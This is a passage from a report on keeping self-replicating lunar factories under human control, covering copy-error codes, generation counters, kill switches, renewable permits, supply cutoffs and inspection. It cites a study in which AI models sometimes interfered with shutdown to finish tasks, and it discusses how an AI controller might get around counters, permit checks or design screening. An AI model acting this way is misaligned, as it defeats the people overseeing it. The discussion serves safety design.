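A fixed controller would also cope badly with situations that nobody had foreseen, which is why von Tiesenhausen wanted one that could learn. If a language model ran the factory, fixing its weights would not fix its behaviour. Language models usually run with fixed weights, but their behaviour still changes with the text they receive and the notes they keep. Designers would have to restrict the model's memory and instructions as well.

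Receive-only communication is meant to stop the machines from combining their computers into something more capable. Ellery and Eiben listed this measure but did not work out the rules for it. The machines could not be strictly receive-only, because supervisors would still need reports from each one. They could send these reports on frequencies that other machines cannot receive.

### Keeping the copies exact

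The remaining measure protects the factory's instructions from copying errors. Freitas and Merkle also recommend exact copying, with each machine passing on a single design and never mixing instructions from two parents, so that evolution has no variation to act on.

The simplest method is to store each bit several times and take a majority vote. Suppose one bit in a million comes out wrong when a machine copies its instructions. The description of NASA's seed has 272 billion bits, so a single copy would contain about 272,000 errors. With three stored versions, the vote fails only if at least two are wrong in the same place. The chance of that is about 3 × (10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, or three in a trillion, which leaves an average of 0.8 errors per copy. With five versions, a population of 1.59 million machines would contain only about four errors in total.

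Voting uses a lot of memory, so spacecraft use more efficient codes. One standard code adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 damaged symbols in each block. Engineers can also apply one code on top of another. Ellery and Eiben considered an error rate of one bit in 10<sup>15</sup> desirable for a population of about a million.

These calculations assume that errors occur independently. A faulty copying head could make the same mistake in all five versions, and the mistake would then pass the vote.

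Ellery and Eiben considered letting the machines learn and evolve within limits, but were sceptical. They wrote that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it gives an illusion of control. That is a good reason not to rely on any one of the six measures, but a less convincing reason to reject imperfect measures altogether, since their own plan combines several.

### A counter that runs out

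Human cells can divide only about 50 times. The ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, shorten with each division, and the cell stops dividing when its telomeres are too short. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposed a similar *generation counter*, a built-in count that drops by one with each copying and allows no more copies once it reaches zero.

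The counter is a row of blank memory cells, called a tail, attached to the memory that holds the machine's instructions. The number of cells is the number of generations still allowed. In each generation, the machine goes through four stages:

1. It removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many copies it will build, normally two.
3. It builds a copy with blank memory and a tail of the new, shorter length.
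4. It copies its instructions into the new machine.

The machine repeats the last two stages for the second copy. It has to shorten its own tail as well as its copies' tails because, unlike a dividing cell, it still exists after copying and can copy itself again.

Suppose the first machine has a tail of three cells. It removes one and builds two copies, which makes three machines with two cells each. Each of those builds two more, which makes nine machines with one cell each. After one more round there are 27 machines with no cells left, and copying stops. In general, if each machine builds *r* copies per generation for *g* generations, the final number is

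N = (1 + r)<sup>g</sup>

With two copies and 13 generations, N is 3<sup>13</sup>, or 1,594,323.

Ellery prefers physically removing a cell to lowering a number in software because removal is more robust. He would use magnetic core memory, which stores each bit in a small magnetic ring and resists radiation. At the 1960s density of about a million bits per cubic metre, the description of NASA's seed would fill 272,000 cubic metres, a cube about 65 metres on each side. Designers could avoid that by using core memory only for the 13-cell tail and denser memory for the rest.

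The weak point is the second counter. A machine that builds one copy per generation doesn't need it, because each shortening of the tail allows exactly one copy. But a machine that builds two has to shorten its tail once and then go through the building stages twice, so it needs the counter to track how many copies it has built. Ellery suggests using a simple toggle switch for this. If the switch sticks, the machine can keep building copies without shortening its tail again.

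If the copies inherited the fault, the tail would still limit each line of descent to 13 generations, but nothing would limit the number of lines. If each machine built one copy at a time, the faulty population would reach about 39 million after 26 building periods and would still be growing, whereas a normal population would have stopped at 1.59 million. Ellery compares this to cancer. Most human tumours produce an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, which lets their cells keep dividing.

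As a further safeguard, Ellery would store a computer virus in every machine, to be activated if the machine started a third copy in one generation. The virus could set all the neural weights to zero, so that the machine printed useless controllers with severed connections. But tiny metal whiskers can grow on electronics and might reconnect some of them, so Ellery also suggests replacing the weights with those of a network that only outputs its own weights. Either version would put sabotage software in every factory, and an attacker or a false alarm might set it off.

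Building only one copy per generation might be better. Ellery prefers two because the population then reaches 1.5 million in 13 generations instead of 20 or 21. But if a machine builds its two copies one after the other, 13 generations take 26 building periods, compared with 21 for 21 generations of single copies. The simpler design would then be faster as well as safer. Two copies per generation save time only if a machine can build both at once, which Darbro and von Tiesenhausen found difficult to support.

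### How reliable would the counter have to be?

A large population gives a rare fault many chances to occur. Suppose one counter in a million fails in a way that allows extra copies. A population of 1.59 million machines would then have 1.6 such failures on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 80%.

To reduce that chance to 1%, the failure rate per copy, *p*, has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)<sup>1,594,323</sup> = 0.01

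which gives *p* = 6.3 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, or about six failures in a billion copies. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing alone. Engineers would need about 480 million tests without a single failure to be 95% confident of it, which is 300 times the number of machines in the whole population.

Using several counters would make the task much easier. If a machine could copy itself only when three independent counters all allowed it, each could fail as often as once in 540 copies and the combined failure rate would still be low enough. About 1,600 tests without a failure would be enough to check each counter. However, any one counter could stop copying by mistake. If each did so once in 540 copies, about one machine in 180 would stop early, which would hardly affect production.

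The counters would have to be independent. Three tails of the same design could all fail for the same reason, such as a robot not removing the cells. Combining a physical tail, a limited supply of salt and a fixed expiry date might be safer, because a single fault is unlikely to affect all three.

A counter offers much less protection against deliberate tampering. A factory that makes memory cells can make a longer tail. Its owner could order one, and an AI controller might do the same to produce more copies. Freitas and Gilbreath pointed out that clever software can get around hardwired rules in a complex system, and that a machine able to repair itself could also rewire itself. Leaving the counter out of the machine's stored plans would probably not hide it, because Richard Laing showed that a machine could copy itself by inspecting its own structure.

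A generation counter also works only if each act of copying is distinct. NASA's growing factory adds one furnace or robot at a time, which the counter would not register as a new generation. Designers of a self-expanding factory would have to limit something else, such as its total mass, its power or the area it may pave. Neither kind of limit controls what the factory makes, so a factory that is no longer allowed to copy itself could still produce weapons.

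### Machines that have to wait for instructions

Another approach is to keep the instructions outside the machines. In a *broadcast architecture*, a central computer sends instructions to many simple machines, which carry them out as they arrive. Freitas and Merkle contrast this with von Neumann's design and both of NASA's lunar factory designs, in which the replicating system carries a full set of plans.

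Living cells work in a similar way. The nucleus holds the DNA and sends out molecules that carry instructions for making particular proteins. Up to ten million small structures called ribosomes follow those instructions, and none of them holds the full plan. Blocking the molecules stops production. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which blocking one type of these molecules cut production of its protein by 98%.

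Broadcasting instructions to the machines would make each one simpler, since it would need less memory and less equipment for interpreting plans. It would also let people switch the machines to a new product quickly. The safety benefit is that a machine cannot continue without the broadcast, whereas a remote power cut-off works only if its signal arrives.

The amount of data is manageable. NASA's 622-megabit-per-second laser link from lunar orbit could have sent the full description of the seed in a little over seven minutes, and one broadcast can serve any number of receivers. But machines doing different jobs need different instructions. A robot with a jammed arm cannot use the same commands as one that is welding. The central computer would have to track conditions across the whole site, which requires detailed reporting that soon becomes difficult as the factory grows. Each robot would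 also need enough software of its own to avoid falling into a pit, because a signal from Earth could arrive too late to stop it.

A second problem is that a machine with as much storage as an ordinary phone could record the full description and replay it. Encryption would not prevent this if the machine also stored the key. Designers would have to give the machines very little memory, which would rule out most capable AI controllers.

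The location of the central computer matters even more. Freitas and Merkle consider broadcasting safest when that computer is large and under people's direct control. If an AI system ran the computer on the Moon, the robots would still depend on it, but the factory as a whole would not depend on people. Broadcasting protects human oversight only if people keep control of the transmitter and the factory cannot build another one.

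### The Foresight guidelines

Many of these ideas appear in voluntary rules for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes the field, developed them during and after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The rules apply to machines built from individual molecules, but most would also make sense for a factory.

Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, reproduce the main points. Artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers should discourage evolution, make copying systems keep records that inspectors can trace, and program an end date into each device. They should also make devices depend on an artificial fuel, a vitamin or a broadcast, and route control signals so that no part of a device can work independently.

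A factory that turns regolith into more factories would break the first of these rules if it had full closure, because the Moon's surface is a natural, uncontrolled environment. It could comply if it still needed people to supply salt, chips or instructions. The guidelines would therefore rule out the self-sufficient factory that some planners want.

The guidelines have no legal force. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, turned them into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5, with no penalty for a low score. He points to the American rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, which many privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. But biologists wrote those rules for experiments they already knew how to do, whereas the builders of a self-replicating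 factory would have no such experience.

In 2003 the guidelines briefly influenced American legislation. The House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of safety standards, including standards for self-replicating machines. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible.

Freitas and Merkle favour a legal ban on any replicator that is not "inherently safe". By "inherently safe" they mean a replicator that cannot survive mutation or evolve, and that does not compete with living things for resources. Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious" but noted that people could relax them later, as they had done with the DNA rules. Strict early rules make particular sense for machines that multiply, because there are fewest to recall at the start.

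### Fast production without free-standing replicators

Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, that fast manufacturing does not require machines that can copy themselves independently. Drexler had helped start the debate in the 1980s by proposing tiny self-replicating assemblers. In Jacobstein's summary of the newer view, a factory can contain many specialised tools, each of which does one small job and passes its product to the next. The factory can grow quickly by making more tools, although no tool can make another by itself. A tool taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

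Under Jacobstein's strict definition, an autonomous replicator must contain both the equipment to build a device like itself and the instructions for doing so.

This is a strong argument against building small free-roaming replicators. If a factory can produce the same goods with fixed tools, there is little reason to accept the extra danger. The argument also applies to parts of the lunar designs. A paving robot from NASA's growing factory could not build another paving robot, so one that wandered off would be a nuisance at worst.

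The argument is much weaker for the factory as a whole. NASA's complete site would have mines, furnaces, assembly robots and a computer with all the plans, so together its machines would meet Jacobstein's definition. Phoenix and Drexler were thinking of factories that receive power and prepared materials from outside. A lunar factory that digs its own ore and builds its own solar panels lacks that protection, though importing a few essential parts or receiving instructions from Earth could restore some of it.

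### Should anyone build them at all?

In a 1983 paper, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman answered the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that intelligent aliens do not exist because we see none of their self-replicating probes. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, Sagan and Newman replied that uncontrolled probes would consume a huge share of the galaxy's raw materials and endanger their makers, so any sensible civilisation would recognise the danger and not build them.

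The absence of visible probes is weak evidence for this view. Freitas argued in 1983 that it can rule out only civilisations whose technology is highly conspicuous and spreads like a cancer. Sagan and Newman also assumed much faster replication than Tipler had. A civilisation with reliable counters could have sent out probes that stopped replicating at a planned number. Ellery calculates that 24 generations would produce 424 billion probes, enough for galactic exploration. That figure adds up the totals from every generation, so it counts surviving machines more than once. His formula gives 3<sup>24</sup>, or 282 billion.

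Ellery rejects abstention as unrealistic because the machines would be so useful. His 2016 article *Are self replicating machines feasible* gives an example. At $2 million per kilogram, landing a one-ton seed on the Moon would cost $2 billion. If the seed made 1,000 copies of itself, which would take fewer than seven generations at two copies each, the landing cost would fall to about $2 million per machine. Savings that large would tempt any government or company with plans for the Moon.

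Jacobstein adds that a ban would leave the technology to whoever ignored it. Even a ban that worked 99.99% of the time could fail because of the remaining 0.01%. He accepts that controls on nuclear weapons have been partly effective, but attributes this to the scarcity of the raw materials, whereas carbon for nanotechnology is available everywhere.

That objection is weaker for the Moon. Regolith is plentiful there, but a seed factory would weigh tons, and only a few countries and companies can land such a load. Other countries could watch the launches. A ban on lunar seeds would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on laboratory research, at least until a factory on the Moon could build and launch seeds itself.

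Rivalry would also push owners to loosen milder limits. If each factory built one copy of itself per generation, an owner who set the counter at nine generations would end up with 512 factories, while a rival that allowed 20 would have more than a million.

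## Could people still switch such a system off?

A generation counter limits how many factories there can be, but it does not shut any of them down. If a counter fails, or a factory does harm without making further copies, people have to stop the machines another way, such as by cutting the power, refusing to renew the factory's permission to work, or no longer sending parts.

### The unpluggability problem

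NASA's 1980 team was not sure that people could always pull the plug on a self-replicating factory. Many people who distrust computers are reassured that they can be unplugged. Freitas and Gilbreath call the team's concern the *unpluggability problem* and state it in two forms.

The team first asked whether designers could give a machine a mechanism that lets outsiders interrupt it and that it cannot get around by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. The answer probably depends on how capable the machine is, since a lathe can't defeat its own off-switch but a skilled engineer could defeat most switches. The team therefore also asked how simple a machine could be and still discover and get around a disabling mechanism inside it. If designers knew that, they could try to keep their machines simpler.

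The team reached no firm conclusion, but thought that such a machine would need at least four abilities.

| Ability | What it means | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept formation | Working out a new idea that nobody supplied, such as what an unfamiliar part is for | Leading systems do this well in many fields |
| Self-inspection | Examining its own structure and programs | Partial: they can read code and records, but have limited insight into their own networks |
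| Automatic programming | Writing and changing software without help | Leading systems do this well |
| Reconfiguration | Physically rebuilding itself or its instruments | Weak: robots still need people for delicate assembly |

A machine would probably need all four to prevent people from switching it off. The team did not know whether all four would be enough, and called for urgent research on the question.

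For now, an off switch is protected mainly by the limits of what robots can do, especially if the switch is hardware. But a self-expanding factory has to inspect, repair and rebuild its own equipment as part of its normal work, so this protection will weaken as the engineering improves. Designers could put the switch where no robot can reach it, but on a site without people, nothing could then repair it when it wore out.

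An AI system would also need a reason to resist. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research found that several AI models in computer tests sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish their tasks. Clear instructions to allow the shutdown usually reduced this behaviour but did not always end it. The tests were simple and did not involve factories, but they suggest that a factory controller could resist a shutdown just because it had work to finish.

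### Cutting the power from Earth

The 1980 team proposed cutting a factory's main bus, which carries current from the power supply to the machines, with a signal sent from Earth over a special channel. Freitas and Gilbreath noted that a factory is easier to cut off than an animal because its power comes from a central supply. The seed in NASA's growing design gets its 1.7 megawatts from one solar canopy, so opening the switches between the canopy and the bus would stop the furnaces and the chemical plant almost at once.

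After the power was cut, mobile robots would run until their batteries were empty, and a factory that stored fuel for the night could keep burning it. The first power station planned by Metzger and colleagues might include a small nuclear reactor, partly so that the industry could restart after a failure. People would have to cut off the reactor too, or it might restart the machines they had just stopped.

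A complete power cut could also destroy the factory. NASA's *VIPER Lunar Operations* describes a solar-powered rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The rover needs heaters to keep its components from freezing and cannot survive more than 50 hours of continuous darkness. Large machines cool more slowly, but many would probably need heating too. If a false alarm could ruin a factory worth billions of dollars, its operators would hesitate to use the switch. They could instead cut power only to the furnaces and assembly robots and leave the heaters on. But if the controller also stayed on, the shutdown would be less secure.

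Machines that carry their own solar panels would be harder to switch off. Dyson imagined robots with panels on top, wheels or tracks, arms for building copies, and a connector that joins them into a power grid. In his scenario, one or two robots released in the Arizona desert could multiply into a one-gigawatt power station within a few years. If each robot supplied 10 kilowatts, that would take 100,000 robots. Disconnecting the grid would cut off its customers, but every robot would still have power.

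People would then need 100,000 working switches. If one in 1,000 failed, 100 robots would keep running, and if their number doubled every year, there would be about 100,000 again after ten years. Frosch's version falls between the two extremes. In the 1979 speech that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, each new machine includes its own solar plant. If each machine were a whole factory, a field of 512 would have 512 main switches, which people could test one by one. The number of independent power sources therefore matters more than the total power.

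### Stop commands and permits

Cutting a factory's power remotely works only if the stop command reaches it. Wall (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*, reports that Starfish Space and NASA gave up on recovering the robotic craft after a fault in orbit. When a single satellite can't receive commands, the investment in it is lost, but a self-expanding factory in the same condition might keep growing.

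The equipment on Earth can fail too. NASA commands its distant spacecraft from three sites, in California, Spain and Australia. Spaceflight Now's *Critical NASA Deep Space ground station in Spain evacuated due to wildfires* (2026) reports that staff had to leave the Spanish site in July, ten months after an antenna in California rotated too far and suffered millions of dollars of damage. Spare stations help, since NASA moved the Spanish site's work to California without interrupting service.

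The alternative is a permit that people have to renew. Each renewal lets the factory work for a set time, and the factory stops when the permit runs out. Some trains use the same principle. The driver has to keep pressing a handle or pedal, so the brakes come on if the driver collapses. A permit resembles the broadcast architecture, in which machines wait for instructions from outside, but it needs only a short coded message instead of a full set of plans.

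A permit that expires unless people renew it is safer than a stop command if contact fails, but it can also halt useful work. NASA's rover hibernates in a sunlit spot for the two weeks each month when Earth is out of sight and nobody can send it commands. A factory near the south pole with no relay satellite would also be out of contact for about 14 days of a 28-day month, and would have to stop if its permit expired during that time.

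| Control | Working days a month | Longest run without contact in a normal month | If contact never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day permit | 15 | 1 day | The factory stops after 1 day |
| Seven-day permit | 21 | 7 days | The factory stops after 7 days |
| 14-day permit | 28 | 14 days | The factory stops after 14 days |
| Stop command only | 28 | 14 days | The factory never stops |

A 14-day permit doesn't disrupt a factory's work in a normal month, and it still stops a factory that has permanently lost contact. Whether 14 days is too long depends on how fast the factory grows. A factory that doubles every year grows by less than 3% in that time, while one that doubles every six weeks grows by 26%.

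Relay satellites would allow shorter permits with less lost work. *Building the Connectivity Backbone for the Next Era of Lunar Exploration* (Waterman, 2026) describes NASA and the European Space Agency as racing to build the communications that lunar business will need. One commercial relay, Intuitive Machines' Altus-1, was still waiting for its parts in the summer. *NASA Delivers Navigation System for Commercial Lunar Relay* (Schauer, 2026) reports that the company received a navigation instrument for it in July.

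Permits also have weaknesses. A rival could halt the factory by jamming the radio link that carries them. The owner could reduce the damage by requiring a permit only for expansion, so that a factory without one would keep heating and repairing its machines but add no new ones. Permits protect people if the link breaks, but they rely on a device inside the factory to check them, and a controller with all four abilities on the 1980 team's list might get around that device.

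Driverless taxis have already shown that machines can cause problems when they wait for people. In December 2025 a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, and the requests built up into a backlog. Some cars stopped in the road while they waited, adding to the traffic jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the failure also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could be a hazard in an earthquake, flood or fire.

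Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could drive "more decisively". That may well be right for taxis, but a factory owner would feel the same pressure to let machines wait less, because the cost of an unnecessary halt is obvious and the value of a permit becomes clear only when something has gone badly wrong.

Restarting can also be difficult. Some of the stopped taxis blocked others, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that people might have to free particular cars first. A factory would have to restart its equipment in the right order too, and some of it might not restart at all. When an aluminium smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the metal can solidify in its cells, and repairs can take months.

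### Stopping the supply of chips

People can also put pressure on a factory from outside by withholding something it needs, such as computer chips. This does not require a working radio link, and robots on the Moon cannot alter a chip plant on Earth. But cutting off chips only stops the factory from growing. Machines that already have chips keep running and can go on making whatever they were making before.

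Stopping shipments gives people less leverage as a factory makes more of its own parts. Metzger and colleagues plan for lunar industry to make 90% of its electronics in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. Each of their first robots contains 15 kilograms of electronics. Suppose a factory has 1,000 such robots, none of which wear out, doubles that number every year and has 1.5 tons of imported electronics in stock when shipments stop.

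| Electronics made on the Moon | Imports needed per robot | Robots it can still build | Growth continues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 kg | 100 | 7 weeks |
| 90% | 1.5 kg | 1,000 | 1 year |
| 95% | 0.75 kg | 2,000 | 19 months |
| 99% | 0.15 kg | 10,000 | 3.5 years |
| 100% | none | no limit from imports | no limit from imports |

At 99%, the factory could grow elevenfold after the shipments stopped. To limit further growth to seven weeks, people would have to keep the stockpile below 15 kilograms. An owner would have good commercial reasons to hold more, because a single failed launch could otherwise halt expansion for months.

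A factory without new chips would decline only slowly. If a tenth of its working robots broke down each year and it had no chips to replace them, half would still be working after six and a half years. Withholding salt or rare metals has a similar weakness. Cutting off supplies is therefore a good way to keep a small factory from becoming a large one, but it works too slowly to be much help in stopping a large one in an emergency.

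SpaceX would own both the lunar factory and the rockets that carry its chips, so outsiders who wanted to cut off the supply would have to rely on the chip makers or on a government with the legal power to order a stop.

### When people cannot afford to stop

Even if the switch works, people may not want to use it. Freitas and Gilbreath asked whether Americans could shut off all their computers, or the Social Security Administration, the agency that pays public pensions. Their most extreme example was the industrial revolution, which they wrote that many people would like to reverse, although doing so would kill hundreds of millions. They concluded that giving up a technology is difficult, and often unwise, once people rely on it.

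The closure of California's last nuclear power plant, Diablo Canyon, was delayed in this way. In 2016 its owner agreed to close both reactors by 2025. The plant supplied nearly a tenth of the state's electricity, and a heatwave in 2020 led to blackouts even with the reactors running. In 2022 lawmakers voted to let the plant stay open until 2030. The operators can stop the nuclear reaction within seconds, but the state did not have enough other power to close the plant.

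That was a planned closure, and most of the lawmakers did not think the plant was an immediate danger. Frightened people may accept much more disruption. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months, although they had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. It managed by saving power and burning more imported gas, oil and coal in its other power stations. But a country that had closed its ordinary factories because automated ones were cheaper might have no substitute.

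A country could also come to depend on automated factories quickly. Suppose they supply 1% of its goods and double their output every year while other production stays the same. After seven years they would supply 56%. Shutting them down would be a minor expense at the start but could cause severe shortages by the end.

A lunar factory might be easier to do without, depending on what it makes. If it supplied electricity to Earth, people would notice a shutdown immediately. If it made satellites that last five years, a six-month halt would reduce the fleet by only about a tenth, leaving time to investigate a fault. Owners could hold regular practice shutdowns while the factory was small and few customers depended on it, to test whether the switch works and find out which customers could not cope without the factory.

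## How could inspectors check what an autonomous factory makes?

People need a reason to switch off a factory, and they may not find one in its owner's reports. An owner who is secretly making weapons, or building more factories than the rules allow, will leave that out, so outsiders would have to check the reports against evidence the owner does not control. Inspectors have done this for decades with nuclear fuel, missiles and chemicals, but never with a factory that builds its own machinery.

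### Weighing the metal

*Material accounting* compares what enters a plant with what leaves it, to detect undeclared production. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use it to check that nuclear fuel does not end up in weapons. They call a gap between the books and the stock *material unaccounted for*, or MUF. The US Department of Energy gives the formula as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

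PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock that inspectors find at the end.

After ten working years, the lunar factory in NASA's growth table makes 51,200 tons of machinery a year. If it starts that year with 2,000 tons of metal in store, refines another 51,200 tons and puts 51,200 tons into declared machines, it should still have 2,000 tons in store. If inspectors find only 1,488 tons, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 512 tons.

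For countable items, such as finished robots, the MUF should be zero. Bulk material has to be weighed, and every weighing has some error. If the scales are accurate to 1%, they could be wrong by 512 tons over the year, so measurement error might explain the whole gap. The missing material might also have been made into five 100-ton seeds, which would become 160 after five doublings.

Random weighing errors mostly cancel over many batches. If the factory weighs its metal in 512 batches of 100 tons, each with a random error of 1%, the total is uncertain by about 23 tons (1 ton × √512), and inspectors would notice one missing seed. But if the scale always reads 1% low, the total will also be 1% low, however many batches are weighed. Inspectors would therefore gain more from a set of reference weights brought from Earth than from extra weighings.

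Inspectors would also have to choose where to weigh the material. At 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, the factory digs up 716,800 tons a year and dumps 665,600 tons as waste. If inspectors calculate output by subtracting waste from soil, independent 1% errors in the two figures make the result uncertain by about 9,800 tons, nearly a fifth of the output. Weighing refined metal is much more accurate, but it misses any metal from a hidden refinery.

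The IAEA sets its inspection goals with two further measures. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. *Detection time* is the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery. For a factory, the significant quantity might be the smallest kit that can grow. That kit weighs 100 tons in NASA's design and 7.7 tons in the plan by Metzger and colleagues, although theirs needs electronics from Earth.

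Frequent checks detect losses sooner. One per cent of a month's output is 43 tons, so a monthly balance would expose the sudden loss of a 100-ton seed. But an owner who took 43 tons every month would still have about five seeds by the end of the year. Stocktaking also reduces output, because a plant usually has to stop for it. A one-week halt each year would lower the factory's annual output by about 2%.

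Material accounting can be slow to reveal a loss, even in a closely watched plant. In 2005, staff at the Sellafield nuclear site in England found that about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe. A discrepancy in the material accounts helped alert them, but the leak had probably begun about eight months earlier.

A perfect balance also doesn't show what the machines are, since missiles and pumps can weigh the same. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, inspectors watched the gates of missile plants. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, because the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 only one. *Nuclear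 Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists continuous gate monitoring as a possible check on suppliers to the chip industry. Gate monitoring would work less well for a self-expanding factory, because its main product may be additions to the factory itself, which would never pass through a gate.

### Approving each job

Inspectors could also control which designs the machines accept. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the necessary cryptography, which software companies already use to protect their updates. A version for a factory might work like this:

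1. A regulator approves a design and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The regulator signs a list of approved hashes with a private key.
3. Each machine tool checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the hash of every file it receives, and refuses any file that is not on the list.
4. The tool records each job, so that inspectors can later compare the records with the products.
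5. When the tool starts up, it runs only signed software, which makes the check hard to remove.

Factory owners sign design files to protect the factory from outsiders. When signing is used for inspection, the regulator holds the key instead, because the check is meant to guard against the owner. The check costs little to run, but each new design has to wait for approval, and a factory that makes machine tools could make one that skips the check.

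Some American states want a looser version in 3D printers, because people use them to make guns. Investigators referred nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017 (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear how many were 3D-printed. Six states tightened their laws on printed or untraceable guns in 2026 (Kiowa County Press, *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*). New York was the first to require printers to block gun designs (Syracuse Law Review, *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*).

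| State | What the measure requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Printers compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject close matches | Law signed in May 2026; applies from 2029, or later if experts find it is not yet feasible |
| California | The state lists approved printers, which accept jobs from only one program | Bill; would ban sales of other printers from March 2029 |
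| Washington | Printers block gun parts in a way that even a skilled user cannot defeat | Bill; up to five years in prison and a $15,000 fine for sellers who break the rule |

No mandate has taken effect yet, so there is no evidence of how well blocking works. 3D Printing Industry points out that the software recognises known files and common variants but does not work out what a part is for. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* gives the example of someone who prints a model elephant with a gun part attached to its side, then cuts the part off. *3D Printer Surveillance*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, compares the task to copy protection, which is also meant to stop a general-purpose machine from doing particular things.

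A list of permitted designs would stop the elephant, because nobody would have approved it. Such a list would not work for hobbyists, who print whatever they like, but it could work for a factory with a fixed catalogue. Screening should therefore work better in a factory than in a home, at least until the factory's controller starts proposing hundreds of new designs a day.

Companies that make DNA to order screen both the customer and the sequence. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), these efforts began with an industry group in 2009 and American government guidance in 2010. ARI's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) lists remaining problems, including desktop machines that make DNA on the customer's premises, rules that differ between countries, and customers who split an order so that no supplier sees all of it.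 AI design tools can also produce variants that screening software misses. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) treats screening as one imperfect safeguard among several, which is probably the right way to treat it in a factory too.

Split orders are a problem for factories because harmless parts can add up to something forbidden. Suppose a factory has 10,000 electric motors, 5% of them wear out each year, and a new seed needs 300. If the controller orders 600 motors a year, all of approved designs, 500 replace worn-out motors and 100 are surplus. After three years, the factory has enough surplus motors for a seed. The same applies to bearings, furnaces and solar panels, since a complete set of spare parts for a factory can be assembled into a second one.

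Inspectors would therefore need running totals of parts for the whole site, to compare with how fast parts wear out. They would have an advantage over DNA suppliers, who do not see one another's orders. They could also require approval for assembly plans, but they would then need evidence of what the robots do. *WaveVerif* (2025) explores checking a robot's movements by the sounds it makes, because ordinary computer security covers commands but not physical actions. The Moon has no air to carry sound, but a sensor on the robot's frame could pick up its vibrations.

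### Chips, gears and magnets

Inspectors who cannot track every part could focus on the few that are hard to make, and advanced AI chips are the best candidates. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes the great majority, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

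*Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to audit each other's chips. Auditors in the chip factories would track new chips, while sales records would help locate old ones. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips.

Tracking would probably miss more of the chips in robots. A motor controller can use a cheap chip that many companies make in huge numbers, so inspectors could realistically track only a robot's main computer.

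Precision reducers are also hard to track. The world makes about 17 million of the three main types a year. If inspectors lost track of 1.5% of them, the missing 255,000 would be enough to build roughly 6,000 to 13,000 humanoid robots, at 20 to 40 reducers per robot. A secret reducer plant would be much easier to build than a secret chip plant.

Magnets for powerful motors come mostly from China, which in April 2025 began to require export licences for some types. Buyers had to state what the magnets were for, and several carmakers paused production while they waited for licences. So a government can track magnets closely if it controls the supply. But some motors need no permanent magnets, and Ellery and Eiben's lunar factory would make its own magnets from aluminium, nickel and cobalt.

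Existing rules for robots mainly concern where the robots come from. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission closed the normal route to approval for new foreign-made models of advanced mobile robots. In *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain*, Bethel, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of what a component does should replace judgements based on its country of origin. They propose machine-readable parts lists that identify every component containing logic. They write that there is currently no established way to certify that a robot component is safe and secure, and that a supplier may depend on other suppliers several steps away.

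Few proposals apply directly to autonomous industry. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components, using financial data and occasional inspections, as an early warning of automation. They rate this highly feasible within one to two years because robots in ordinary commercial use would be widespread and hard to hide. They expect secret robot programmes to be harder to monitor.

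Plan A also includes a robot quota, which for the United States would be 80 million in 2032. An undercount of 1% would miss 800,000 robots. The count also depends on the definition of a robot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an industry definition of a mechanism "programmable in two or more axes with a degree of autonomy", which could lead to disputes over whether automated machine tools count as robots.

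### Watching from orbit

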